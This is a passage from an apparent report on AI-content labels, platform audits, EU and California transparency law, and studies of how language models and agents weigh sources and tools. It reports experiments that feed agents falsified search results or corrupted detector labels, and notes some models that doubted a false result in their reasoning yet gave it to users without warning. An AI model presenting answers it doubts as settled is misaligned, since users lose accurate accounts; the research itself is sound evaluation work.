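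AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* instead examined content already appearing in search results. It found only 13 AI-generated posts among Instagram's top results, and three of them (23%) had labels. With so few posts, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 54%. Auditors using this method also have to judge which posts are AI-made, and they may miss the most convincing ones. On TikTok, AI Forensics often found creators' disclosures buried in long lists of hashtags.

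These audits measure only how often platforms miss AI content. To estimate how often a label is wrong, auditors would also have to upload genuine photographs, including retouched ones. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, but a total like this doesn't show how many AI videos TikTok missed or how many videos it labelled wrongly.

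The industry is still expanding its use of metadata. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in 2026 (Gutelle, 2026). But membership does not guarantee that a company applies the standard, since Meta was already a member when Indicator found images from Meta's generator without Content Credentials.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Suppose a platform labels every image that is more likely than not to be AI-made, and 10% of its images are. The platform then labels an image only if the evidence that it is AI-made has a likelihood ratio above 9. The ratios in this table are invented.

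| Evidence about the image | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AI | What viewers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted record from an AI generator | 1,000 | 99% | "AI" |
| A detector score just above the cut-off | 10 | 53% | "AI" |
| A detector score just below the cut-off | 8 | 47% | No label |
| A trusted record from a camera | 0.01 | 0.1% | No label |

The two middle images have nearly the same evidence behind them but look different to viewers, while the first two look identical. If 60 of every 100 labelled images were like the first and 40 like the second, about 80 would be AI-made. A viewer who knew that figure would trust the label too little on the first kind of image and too much on the second.

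A viewer also can't properly combine the label with other evidence. Suppose a journalist has independent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10, that a labelled image is genuine. That would lower the probability that the image is AI-generated to 92% for the first image and 10% for the second. The platform has the information that distinguishes these cases but leaves it out of the label.

A label could keep some of this information without a percentage by distinguishing "the generator's signed record indicates AI" from "the uploader says this is AI" and "a detector suggests AI". Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* likewise suggests researching displays that separate high-confidence signals from weaker ones.

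### How labels change what people believe

Viewers can draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label as well as from a label. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied missing labels, using fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings made the false headlines that carried them slightly less believable. But people who saw warnings on some headlines rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. In a second experiment, on what people would share, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, so that a missing warning no longer suggested that someone had checked the headline.

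When somebody is checking content, a missing warning is evidence, so some extra trust in unlabelled items is reasonable. It is a mistake, though, to assume that the checking is thorough. These experiments tested warnings about falsehood, so the effect on trust may be larger or smaller for AI labels. If the effect carries over, it would do the most harm on platforms that miss most AI content.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It arose because people assumed that AI had written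 the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision.

True items therefore lose credibility when labelled, though much less than if they had been called false. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, states that a label should inform people about artificial origin, not about trustworthiness. The experiments suggest that many people will treat it as a judgement on both.

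There is less evidence about labels that express uncertainty. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng et al., 2023) reports a closely related experiment, in which 595 people judged social media posts before and after seeing a record of each item's history. The records often helped people doubt deceptive media. But when a record was marked as incomplete or invalid, some people also came to disbelieve honest media. Records are often incomplete for innocent reasons, so an incomplete record should have changed their minds very little.

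That result doesn't show how people would react to "possibly AI-generated" or "70% likely to be AI-generated". People often misread weak evidence of guilt in Martire's courtroom experiments, which is a reason for caution. A platform could test such wording on items of known origin and check whether viewers' beliefs move about as much as the evidence warrants.

Bontcheva and colleagues report that, in tests for the EU's new icons, people in several member states noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified". The EU's code now offers one icon for "AI generated" and another for "AI modified", a distinction that would have avoided much of the confusion over Meta's first label. But even a clear icon can be put on the wrong picture, and viewers can draw the wrong conclusion when a picture has no icon.

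### When a signal leads to demotion or removal

YouTube says its automatic labels are informational and not a penalty. Other measures take away some or all of a creator's audience. According to Compare the Cloud, Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos on its Spotlight feed in August 2026, and LinkedIn now uses classifiers to show "AI slop" to fewer people. In January 2026, YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under its policy on "inauthentic content".

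These rules depend on different facts. A watermark is directly relevant to whether AI generated a whole video, but much less relevant to whether the video is slop, since people can make careful or worthless videos with or without AI. The flood photographer should be safe from a rule against wholly AI-generated content, but she could still lose viewers if the platform's detector can't tell editing from generation.

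Under the threshold formula given earlier, a platform should require a higher probability to demote a post than to label it, and a still higher probability to close an account. Even a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag 10,000 of every 10 million genuine uploads. Those uploaders need a way to appeal to a reviewer who considers evidence other than the detector's score. For the photographer, that evidence could be the original camera file.

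An appeal against a label can also fail when the facts aren't in dispute. The photographer did use AI, so a reviewer who checks only the metadata will uphold the label. The appeal can help her only if the reviewer also considers whether the label misleads viewers.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main rules apply from these dates:

| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
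| 2 August 2026 | Providers must mark the output of new AI systems; deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text | Large AI providers must embed hidden disclosures and offer a free checking tool |
| 30 September 2026 | | An amendment, SB 1000, extends these duties to smaller providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty extends to systems already on the market in August | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Large platforms must detect provenance data and let users inspect it |
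| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the code must make their watermark checks work together | |
| 1 January 2028 | | Makers of cameras and other recording devices get their own duties |

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the EU's four-month extension covered only the marking of output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) confirms that the extension has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

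### The European rules

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to providers, who supply generative AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally, though news reports sometimes describe it as a duty on platforms to label AI content. A platform must mark images from its own generator, but not a picture that a user made elsewhere. Someone who posts a deepfake for purely personal reasons isn't a deployer. The disclosure duty for text covers only text on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

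The code of practice describes one way to comply. For most images, audio and video, signatories use both signed metadata and a watermark. They must also offer a tool that checks for their own marks, free in most cases. Signatories that run platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata, so a picture can lose correct metadata on upload without anyone breaking the code.

Signatories must measure the error rates of their marking and detection, and show that these are low on varied content, including content from other sources. But the code sets no maximum rate, and companies can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They must give documentation to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish the rates. The standard also applies to all their techniques combined, so even a published figure might not show how reliable the watermark alone is.

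An earlier draft of the code, quoted by the news site PYMNTS, would have had companies let users check content "with confidence scores", but the final text has no such requirement. The checking tool does have to tell users, where feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or a detector. That is useful because the experts who wrote the code judged that detectors that work without a mark weren't yet mature enough to meet the law's standards. Companies may restrict such detectors, and watermark checks on plain text, to verified experts such as journalists and researchers.

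People can also ask for a digitally signed copy of a result, with a timestamp, the tool's name and a code that identifies the file. This would help someone like Orion Newby, the Adelphi student, show what a tool reported and when, but not how often the tool is wrong.

The code gives uploaders no right of appeal. Deployers who sign it must review well-supported reports that a label is wrong and fix mistakes without undue delay, but the code only encourages them to provide a channel for such reports. The Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove or demote their posts, and requires platforms to publish indicators of the error rates of their automated moderation. A label that leaves a post equally visible doesn't clearly fall under those rules.

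### California's AI Transparency Act

California's act covers images, video and audio, but not text, so it has no effect on disputes over essays. The act had been in effect for only weeks when SB 1000 changed it, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The act originally applied to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but the amended version applies to any generative AI system open to the public in California, with temporary exceptions for assistive technology.

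Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that names the company and system, gives the time and now indicates whether AI created or altered the content. Cropping, resizing and colour changes count as "minor modifications" and don't trigger the duty. Erasing a sign, as the flood photographer did, probably would, but the disclosure would then indicate that AI altered the photo rather than created it. A platform that showed viewers this distinction could avoid repeating Meta's mistake.

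SB 1000 also renamed the free checking tool that the act requires, from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool can check only for output from the provider's own system. It also makes users less likely to read "no disclosure found" as "not AI".

From January 2027, the act will also apply to social networks, file-sharing and messaging services, and search engines with more than two million monthly users, according to National Law Review. The California Legislature's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* requires them to let users inspect provenance data and, where technically feasible, not to knowingly strip it from uploads. These requirements fill a gap in the European code.

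That duty may be narrower by the time it starts. The California Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026) describes a bill that would limit the ban on stripping provenance data to content that users download. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a measure on watermark deletion and access to metadata among the laws signed on 30 September, but its summary doesn't make clear whether this is the same bill.

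California's act sets no maximum error rate, doesn't require confidence levels and gives uploaders no right to appeal a label. Providers must collect feedback on how well their checking tools work and use it to improve them. But users can report only the mistakes they notice, and someone who checks a stranger's picture usually can't tell if the result is wrong.

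## Whether language models weigh evidence by its source

People who want to check a claim often ask a language model, which reads several web pages and combines them into one answer. Those pages may disagree, copy one another or come from sources of very different quality. To weigh them well, a model has to recognise where each claim comes from, use that information in its answer, and give it the right amount of weight. In recent experiments that tested these abilities separately, many models recognised the better source but hardly used that information in their answers.

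### Recognising the better source without using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests 13 models on 500 short scenarios written for the study. In one test, two observers give conflicting reports about the same fact, and the model has to choose which report to accept. One observer was correct in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in only four of eight. The researchers then swap the two track records, leave everything else unchanged and ask again in a fresh conversation. They separately ask the model which observer has the better record.

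The effect is 0 percentage points if swapping the records never changes the model's choice, and 100 if the model always switches to the observer who now has the better record. Zhang and colleagues measured in the same way how much the model's choice depends on whether reports come from independent observations and on which report appears first. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

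| Model | Recognises the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence | Effect of text order (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
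| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identifies the better record, yet swapping the records has no effect on its choices. Occasional misreading of the records can't explain this kind of result. When the researchers kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better record both times, swapping the records still moved its choices by only 0.7 points. The order of the reports moved its choices by 44 points, although order has no bearing on which report is true.

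GPT-6 Sol reverses its choice every time but hardly reacts to independence, while GPT-5.4 does nearly the opposite. GPT-6 Sol did react to independence in a separate test, where two messengers passed on either the same observation or two different ones. This difference moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points and GPT-5.4's by 75. The scenarios behind the table also varied the track records, and GPT-6 Sol may have followed those so closely that independence could rarely change its choice.

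GPT-6 Sol's full reversal shows that track records decide its choices, but it doesn't show that the model is well calibrated. Suppose that exactly one of two reports is true, that both were equally probable beforehand, and that one observer is right 7/8 of the time and the other 1/2 of the time. The better observer's report then has a likelihood ratio of 7 and the other's has a ratio of 1, so the better observer's report has an 87.5% probability of being true. A model that assigned it a probability of 51% and a model that assigned it 99.9% would both choose that report every time and score 100 on the swap test.

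Even 87.5% is too high, because eight reports are a small sample. If every level of accuracy was equally plausible before those reports, the better observer's expected accuracy is 80%, and so is the probability that this observer is right. That is too low for anyone who needs 91% before acting, like the instructor in the earlier example, but the model's choice alone doesn't show this.

Better prompts can make some models use what they recognise. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the swap effect for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 to 26 points. Arranging those facts by source did not increase the effect, but a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64 points. The effect for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 point with every prompt.

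### Preferring a type of source, until someone repeats the claim

Web pages rarely come with a track record, so a model can often judge a source only by its type. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer, first without sources and then with an invented source attached to each fact. Eleven of the models favoured facts attributed to government agencies or newspapers over facts attributed to private individuals or social media users.

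That ranking is sensible, but repetition easily overturned it. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and tried three ways of adding support for the users' version:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift in probability |
|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 30 points |
| Two different users each post the same table | 34 points |
| One table names two different users as its sources | 6 points |

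A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 1, but a second user could add some. The models nevertheless shifted much more in response to repeated text than to a second user, which moved them only about 4 to 6 points.

Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by almost four-fifths. The fix may not work on real web pages, where copies differ in wording and some repeated reports are independent.

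The models' stated credibility judgements did not reliably predict their behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, in 195 comparisons across models and source types. In 38 of them, the model named one type as more credible but had favoured the other when answering questions.

Larger models may be better at discounting reports that copy the same source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented news outlets. Two locally run models accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, and they ignored a note that all the reports reprinted one wire story. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account. However, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that an instruction about copies can also make a model discount evidence that isn't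 a copy.

### LaunderBench: five pages, one anonymous guess

Web pages aren't labelled as sharing an origin, so a model has to work it out from the links. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 invented claims, each with five web pages that all trace back to one weak source. In one scenario, every page gives 1204 as the founding date of a place called Veramoor, and their citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini answered that the date was "widely documented".

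The researchers call this citation laundering. They also wrote 96 controls, in which at least two independent primary records support the claim, to catch models that doubt everything. Another model read each answer and judged whether it presented the claim as established. Seven of the 12 models presented 29% to 96% of the weakly sourced claims as established. The other five did so for only 0% to 5%, and still accepted 79% to 100% of the controls.

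In a further test, Jiao and colleagues gave every page the same neutral wording and varied only the citation links. In one version of each scenario, the links led to a single origin, and in the other they led to two independent origins.

For nine of the models, the table shows the likelihood ratio of the verdict "established" as a signal that a claim's sources are independent. This is the rate at which the model gave that verdict to claims with independent sources, divided by the rate for single-origin claims. Where a model never gave the verdict to single-origin claims, the ratio is calculated with an assumed rate of 3%, about the highest true rate consistent with zero cases in 100.

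| Model | "Established": one weak origin | "Established": independent records | Likelihood ratio | Links only: one origin | Links only: two origins | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 1.0 | 99% | 99% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 1.4 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 1.6 | 89% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 3.4 | 98% | 98% | 1.0 |
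| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 50 | 68% | 75% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | at least 26 | 53% | 62% | 1.2 |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 20 | 12% | 71% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | at least 32 | 4% | 93% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | at least 31 | 0% | 50% | at least 17 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded sharply when nothing but the links changed. Haiku and Sonnet had done well on the original claims because they reacted to the wording of the weak source, such as the forum author's admission. When the wording was neutral, they called most single-origin claims established. A real source that is weak but sounds confident could therefore mislead them.

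Opus accepted only half of the claims with two origins, but that isn't necessarily a mistake, since two unverified pages can both be wrong. The links-only test used one style of page and one answer per case, so the ratios could change with different material.

Showing a model where claims came from did not always keep it from accepting weakly sourced ones. On a subset of 30 such claims, GPT-4o-mini called 22 established even with a complete map of the citations. It called none established when the researchers told it explicitly what kind of source the claims rested on.

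### How a correct judgement gets lost in a summary

In many AI systems, one step reads the sources and a later step writes the answer from a summary. Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sourcing of the 100 weak claims, and it correctly marked 97 as weak or circular. They then had it summarise the pages and answer from the summary alone, and it described 76 of the 100 claims as established. When they attached GPT-4o's own assessment of the sourcing to the summary, the number fell to 3.

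GPT-4o could therefore judge the sources, but its summaries didn't reliably preserve that judgement. The attached verdict did, and it worked equally well as a fixed English sentence or a structured data field.

This remedy depends on a correct verdict. GPT-4o-mini identified only 23 of the 100 weak claims, and with its own verdicts attached it still called 73 established. When Claude Opus supplied the verdicts, four OpenAI models called none of the weak claims established in 400 answers and accepted all 384 controls. Jiao and colleagues also tested a deliberately poor judge. When its verdict wrongly described the sources as independent, the OpenAI models called the claim established in 159 of 164 answers.

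The later model follows the verdict without checking it, so an error in the first step reaches every answer that depends on that verdict. Like a platform's yes-or-no label, a bare verdict also leaves out how strong the evidence was. A system that passed on a likelihood ratio and its basis would preserve more information, but none of these experiments tested whether the later model would use it properly.

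### Changing the answer by the right amount

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models' reactions with an exact Bayesian answer. They gave two small models multiple-choice questions with four options, plus a hint from a predictor whose accuracy the prompt stated. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. A hint towards an option then has a likelihood ratio of

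**LR = r / [(1 − r) / 3] = 3r / (1 − r)**

A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hint has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio is 57 at 95% accuracy and 0.16 at 5%, where the hint is evidence against the option it names. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore multiply the odds of the hinted option by about 360.

The researchers had each model answer every question at least 200 times and calculated the odds from the share of answers. The same change in stated accuracy multiplied the odds by only 4.3 for Qwen 3.5-2B and 1.5 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the hinted option even when told that the predictor was never right. A plainer negative hint, "the answer is not (X)", did move them away from X. These models are tiny, and larger ones may do much better.

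Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, studied how seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters change their estimates over a conversation. In the simplest task, the model sees one coin flip per turn for 100 turns and predicts the next flip. If every bias of the coin is equally plausible at the start, the correct probability of heads is

**(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)**

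After 6 heads in 8 flips, that is 70%. All the models tended to move in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often overshot towards 0% or 100%.

Overstating the strength of each signal does more harm as signals accumulate. Suppose an editor starts at even odds that a picture is authentic and receives three independent signals in favor, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The probability should rise to 89%. A model that treats each ratio as 4 would report 98%, and the editor might publish a picture that still needed checking.

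BayesBench also shows that a model can infer something relevant without using it well. In one task, models read a user's film ratings, worked out which of four types of viewer the user was, and predicted the user's rating for another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how far the models' answers were from the Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, this distance fell from 61 to 45 for the type of viewer but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating. Some distance was unavoidable because the models saw only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions, but that doesn't explain why the larger model's predictions were further off.

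A medical task in which some patients exaggerated their symptoms or played them down had a similar result. The strongest models gave a probability of about 80% to the patient's true reporting style, but models often failed to correct for that style when judging urgency. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models classed 54% to 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies. All seven models come from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so these figures may not describe current systems.

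Who presents the evidence can also affect its weight. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for a prior probability, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and a posterior. They then compared the stated posterior with the one implied by the model's other numbers. The two typically differed by about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 45 for Mistral 7B. An opinion also counted for more when it came from the user than when it came from a third party. This change in source raised the odds of the favoured outcome by about 8% for GPT-4o-mini and roughly tripled them for the smallest Llama model.

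Making a model harder to sway doesn't solve this problem if it also becomes harder to correct. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. All four appropriately followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, but the test had no Bayesian benchmark for how much more often they should have followed it. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 was much less easily swayed by users than Sonnet 5, but it also ignored most of the trustworthy source's corrections.

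Training can aim at the correct rule directly. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability p, and a source that is right with probability r supports the only alternative. The odds in favour of the model's answer become

**[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) / r]**

These odds fall below 1 exactly when r is greater than p, so the model should switch only if the source is more reliable than its own answer. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) trained models on examples of this rule. After training, the models' threshold for switching rose with their initial confidence, and they followed a source's stated reliability rather than its prestige. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained two models on exact answers for reports that may share the same underlying evidence, which also improved their updates. Both projects gave the models reliability data that a model reading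 the open web would have to estimate.

### Models that condemn someone else's Bayesian judgement

Language models may also have to assess another person's reasoning, for example when an investigator has used a base rate in a misconduct report. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make their own judgment and assess another person's in the same conversation, using a design from a 2019 study of people.

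Each model first read that a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. It estimated how likely each person was to be the pilot, then estimated again after learning that one of them had recently spoken to air traffic control. Both models' answers were close to what Bayes' rule required. After some unrelated questions, each model read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. It rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness.

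People in the 2019 study gave median ratings of 3 to 4. Across 840 conversations with each model, the median rating on every scale was 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness every time. Vitali and Banaji call these low ratings hypocrisy, because the models had just used base rates themselves.

The surgery example supports the charge less than it seems to. In a separate experiment, the models almost always put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero. If so, anyone who has performed surgery must be a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be one and Person X is wrong. But this doesn't explain why both models also condemned similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. Someone can carve a pig without being a butcher, so the base rate still matters in that case.

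All these examples involve gender, so the models' responses may have been a reaction to a stereotype rather than to Bayes' rule. A statement that 10% of the essays in a class are AI-written might not produce the same reaction. Both models are also old, and the study doesn't show how newer ones would respond.

### A missing test with watermarks and detectors

None of these studies gave a model a watermark result, a signed record or an AI detector's score and asked how probable it was that AI had made the item. The studies that covered the newest models, by Zhang, Jiao, Shapira and their colleagues, recorded only those models' choices or the wording of their answers, which can't show how well calibrated the models are. Schuster, Guo, Samanta, Atwell and their colleagues measured probabilities or asked models for them, as did Vitali and Banaji, but they used older or very small models.

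Most of the claims were also invented, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. This makes the tests cleaner, but it removes the reputations that real sources have and can create new reasons for doubt. Claude Sonnet did not classify 13 of the LaunderBench controls as established, partly because the pages had placeholder web addresses.

Researchers could directly test how models weigh provenance signals by using cases with known answers, such as the instructor's flagged essay, which has a 91% chance of being AI-written at a 10% base rate. The prompt could add that the detector always gives identical text the same result and has flagged this essay twice. A model that then answered above 91% would be counting one flag twice. To check whether the model was reasoning from the error rates or repeating a familiar figure, they could raise the false positive rate from 1% to 9%, which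 would lower the correct answer to 53%.

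## How AI agents use detectors and other unreliable tools

An AI agent is a language model that can run other programs, called tools, and decide what to do with their output. A social media platform might give an agent a reported picture and access to several image detectors. The agent sends the file to a detector, reads the score, and then calls another tool, answers the user or acts, for example by removing the post. Often no person sees the score before the agent acts.

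### Copying the tool's answer

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, measured how much judgement an agent adds to a tool. An agent built on an open Qwen2.5 model had to sort research papers into 40 subject areas from their titles and abstracts. Its tool was a graph neural network, a classifier that also uses the citations between papers. The agent could call the tool up to six times per paper to get a predicted subject, a score that flagged predictions likely to be wrong, or the probability of a link to another paper.

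The 7-billion-parameter agent gave the same answer as the tool for about 98% of papers. In 83% of cases it called the tool once, read the predicted subject and never asked for the warning score. Among models that could use the tool at all, agreement with the tool rose with model size, from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion.

Copying the tool's answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent that is much weaker than its tool should usually defer to it. Without any tool, the largest model was right for 16% to 42% of papers, depending on the group, while the classifier was right for 30% to 71%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model deferred less often and was less accurate than the tool as a result, so larger models agree with the tool more partly because they are more competent.

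Wang and Vemuri estimate how much the agent loses by copying by comparing it with someone who always picks the best of several methods in hindsight. One of those methods, looking up the subjects of neighbouring papers, beat the classifier by 81% to 71% where neighbours mostly shared a subject. But the agent with the classifier could not have used this lookup, which was available only to a separate version of the agent. Its clearer failure was not checking a warning score, which would have taken one more call.

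Near-total copying may also be specific to Qwen. Mistral and OLMo models of similar size agreed with the classifier on only 53% and 60% of papers. Their accuracy was 32% and 36%, compared with the classifier's 49%, so they often rejected its answer when it was right.

### Whether larger models do better

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. They altered the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer. For example, they put the name of a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz, in search results about Germany's chancellor.

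On average, the models repeated such plausible false search results 68% of the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false answer 56% of the time. Some switching is reasonable, since facts change and a model's memory can be out of date. But the models also switched more than half the time on facts that never change. Without searching, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered results.

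Some models questioned a false result in their written reasoning, and even mentioned the correct answer, but then gave the user the false one, usually without a warning. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading feedback can leave an agent worse off than having no feedback.

Larger models generally adopted fewer false outputs, although this didn't hold for every tool. Wang and Vemuri found the opposite trend. Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using a subset of the questions. All four adopted about half of the false results and replaced 33% to 40% of their own correct answers. The problem therefore isn't confined to small open models, but Qwen2.5's near-total copying is a poor guide to how often stronger models will adopt false results.

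Strong models can do much better when the prompt describes how reliable a source is. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) uses 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and decides three times whether to rely on it, check it or help it. The prompt gives the costs and the rules for the partner's performance, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 97% of the scenarios and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 57%, but few detectors come with such complete information.

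### One corrupted detector out of four

An agent with several detectors also has to decide which to believe when they disagree. Zhang (2026) studied this in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, using records of network traffic instead of images. Four detectors labelled each record as harmless or an attack. A language model read each label and the confidence reported with it, then gave a verdict or abstained. Zhang then replaced the output of one, two or three detectors with the same wrong label.

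With all four detectors intact, the models were 97% to 100% accurate. With one corrupted, accuracy fell to between 50% and 72% for models that simply read the detectors' results. These models rarely adopted the false label, but they abstained on many records, and Zhang counted abstentions as errors. With three corrupted, accuracy was 13% at most, and the models adopted the false label about half the time.

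When the models abstained, they nearly always cited the conflict between detectors, even when three of the four agreed. When they adopted a false label, they nearly always cited the number of detectors that supported it. They mostly counted the detectors on each side, although the detectors differed greatly in accuracy. A formula that weighted each detector by its measured reliability was 98% accurate with one detector corrupted, but it too failed when three were corrupted.

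Zhang's remedy has three steps:

1. A program takes an equal vote of the detectors, ignoring their stated confidence, and measures how much they disagree.
2. An independent check compares the raw traffic with labelled examples and finds the most similar kind.
3. If the detectors conflict, or the check contradicts the vote, the system examines the leading candidates further. Either a fixed rule or a language model then gives the verdict.

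With three detectors corrupted, the remedy raised the language models' accuracy from at most 8% to between 84% and 88%. The fixed rule did about as well or better in every other condition, and was perfect with up to two detectors corrupted. But these results depend heavily on the independent check, which was always right on its own.

Zhang then put errors into the check's labelled examples, which cut its accuracy to between 59% and 90%. The system now overruled four correct detectors whenever the check was wrong. Counting the check as a fifth vote instead worked better, with at least 98% accuracy, when at most one detector was corrupted, but worse when two or more were. Measuring an independent check's error rate is therefore as necessary as measuring the detectors' error rates.

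Zhang used only open language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and stronger models might weigh the four detectors better. Relying on a check whose accuracy has not been measured would still be a weakness, because the fixed rule has the same problem.

### An agent that audits its image detectors

In *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) built an agent to examine images that may have been generated, edited, spliced or face-swapped. It has seven detectors, each designed for only some of these manipulations. A face-swap detector's score for a landscape is meaningless, even when it is high.

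The agent first scores the image with all seven detectors, three of which also mark the regions that look altered. A separate language-model "auditor" for each detector then examines the image, the score and a short "tool card" describing the detector's purpose and how to read its output. The auditor discards the result if the detector doesn't suit the image or its output makes little sense. Finally, a judge model uses the image and the remaining results to decide whether the image is authentic and which detector to rely on.

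Li and colleagues compared versions of this agent with simple fusion, which averages the scores of detectors for the same manipulation and flags an image if any detector's score is above 0.5. The table gives results for 100 manipulated and 100 authentic images from collections that none of the detectors had been trained on. The likelihood ratio in the last column is the ratio of the two flagging rates.

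| Version | Manipulated images flagged | Authentic images flagged | Correct overall | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fusion | 100% | 93% | 53.5% | 1.1 |
| One model audits and judges | 96% | 63% | 66.5% | 1.5 |
| Separate auditors, plain judge | 98% | 61% | 68.5% | 1.6 |
| Separate auditors, judge warned about conflicts and false alarms | 95% | 53% | 71.0% | 1.8 |
| The same, with GPT-5 as judge | 86% | 18% | 84.0% | 4.8 |

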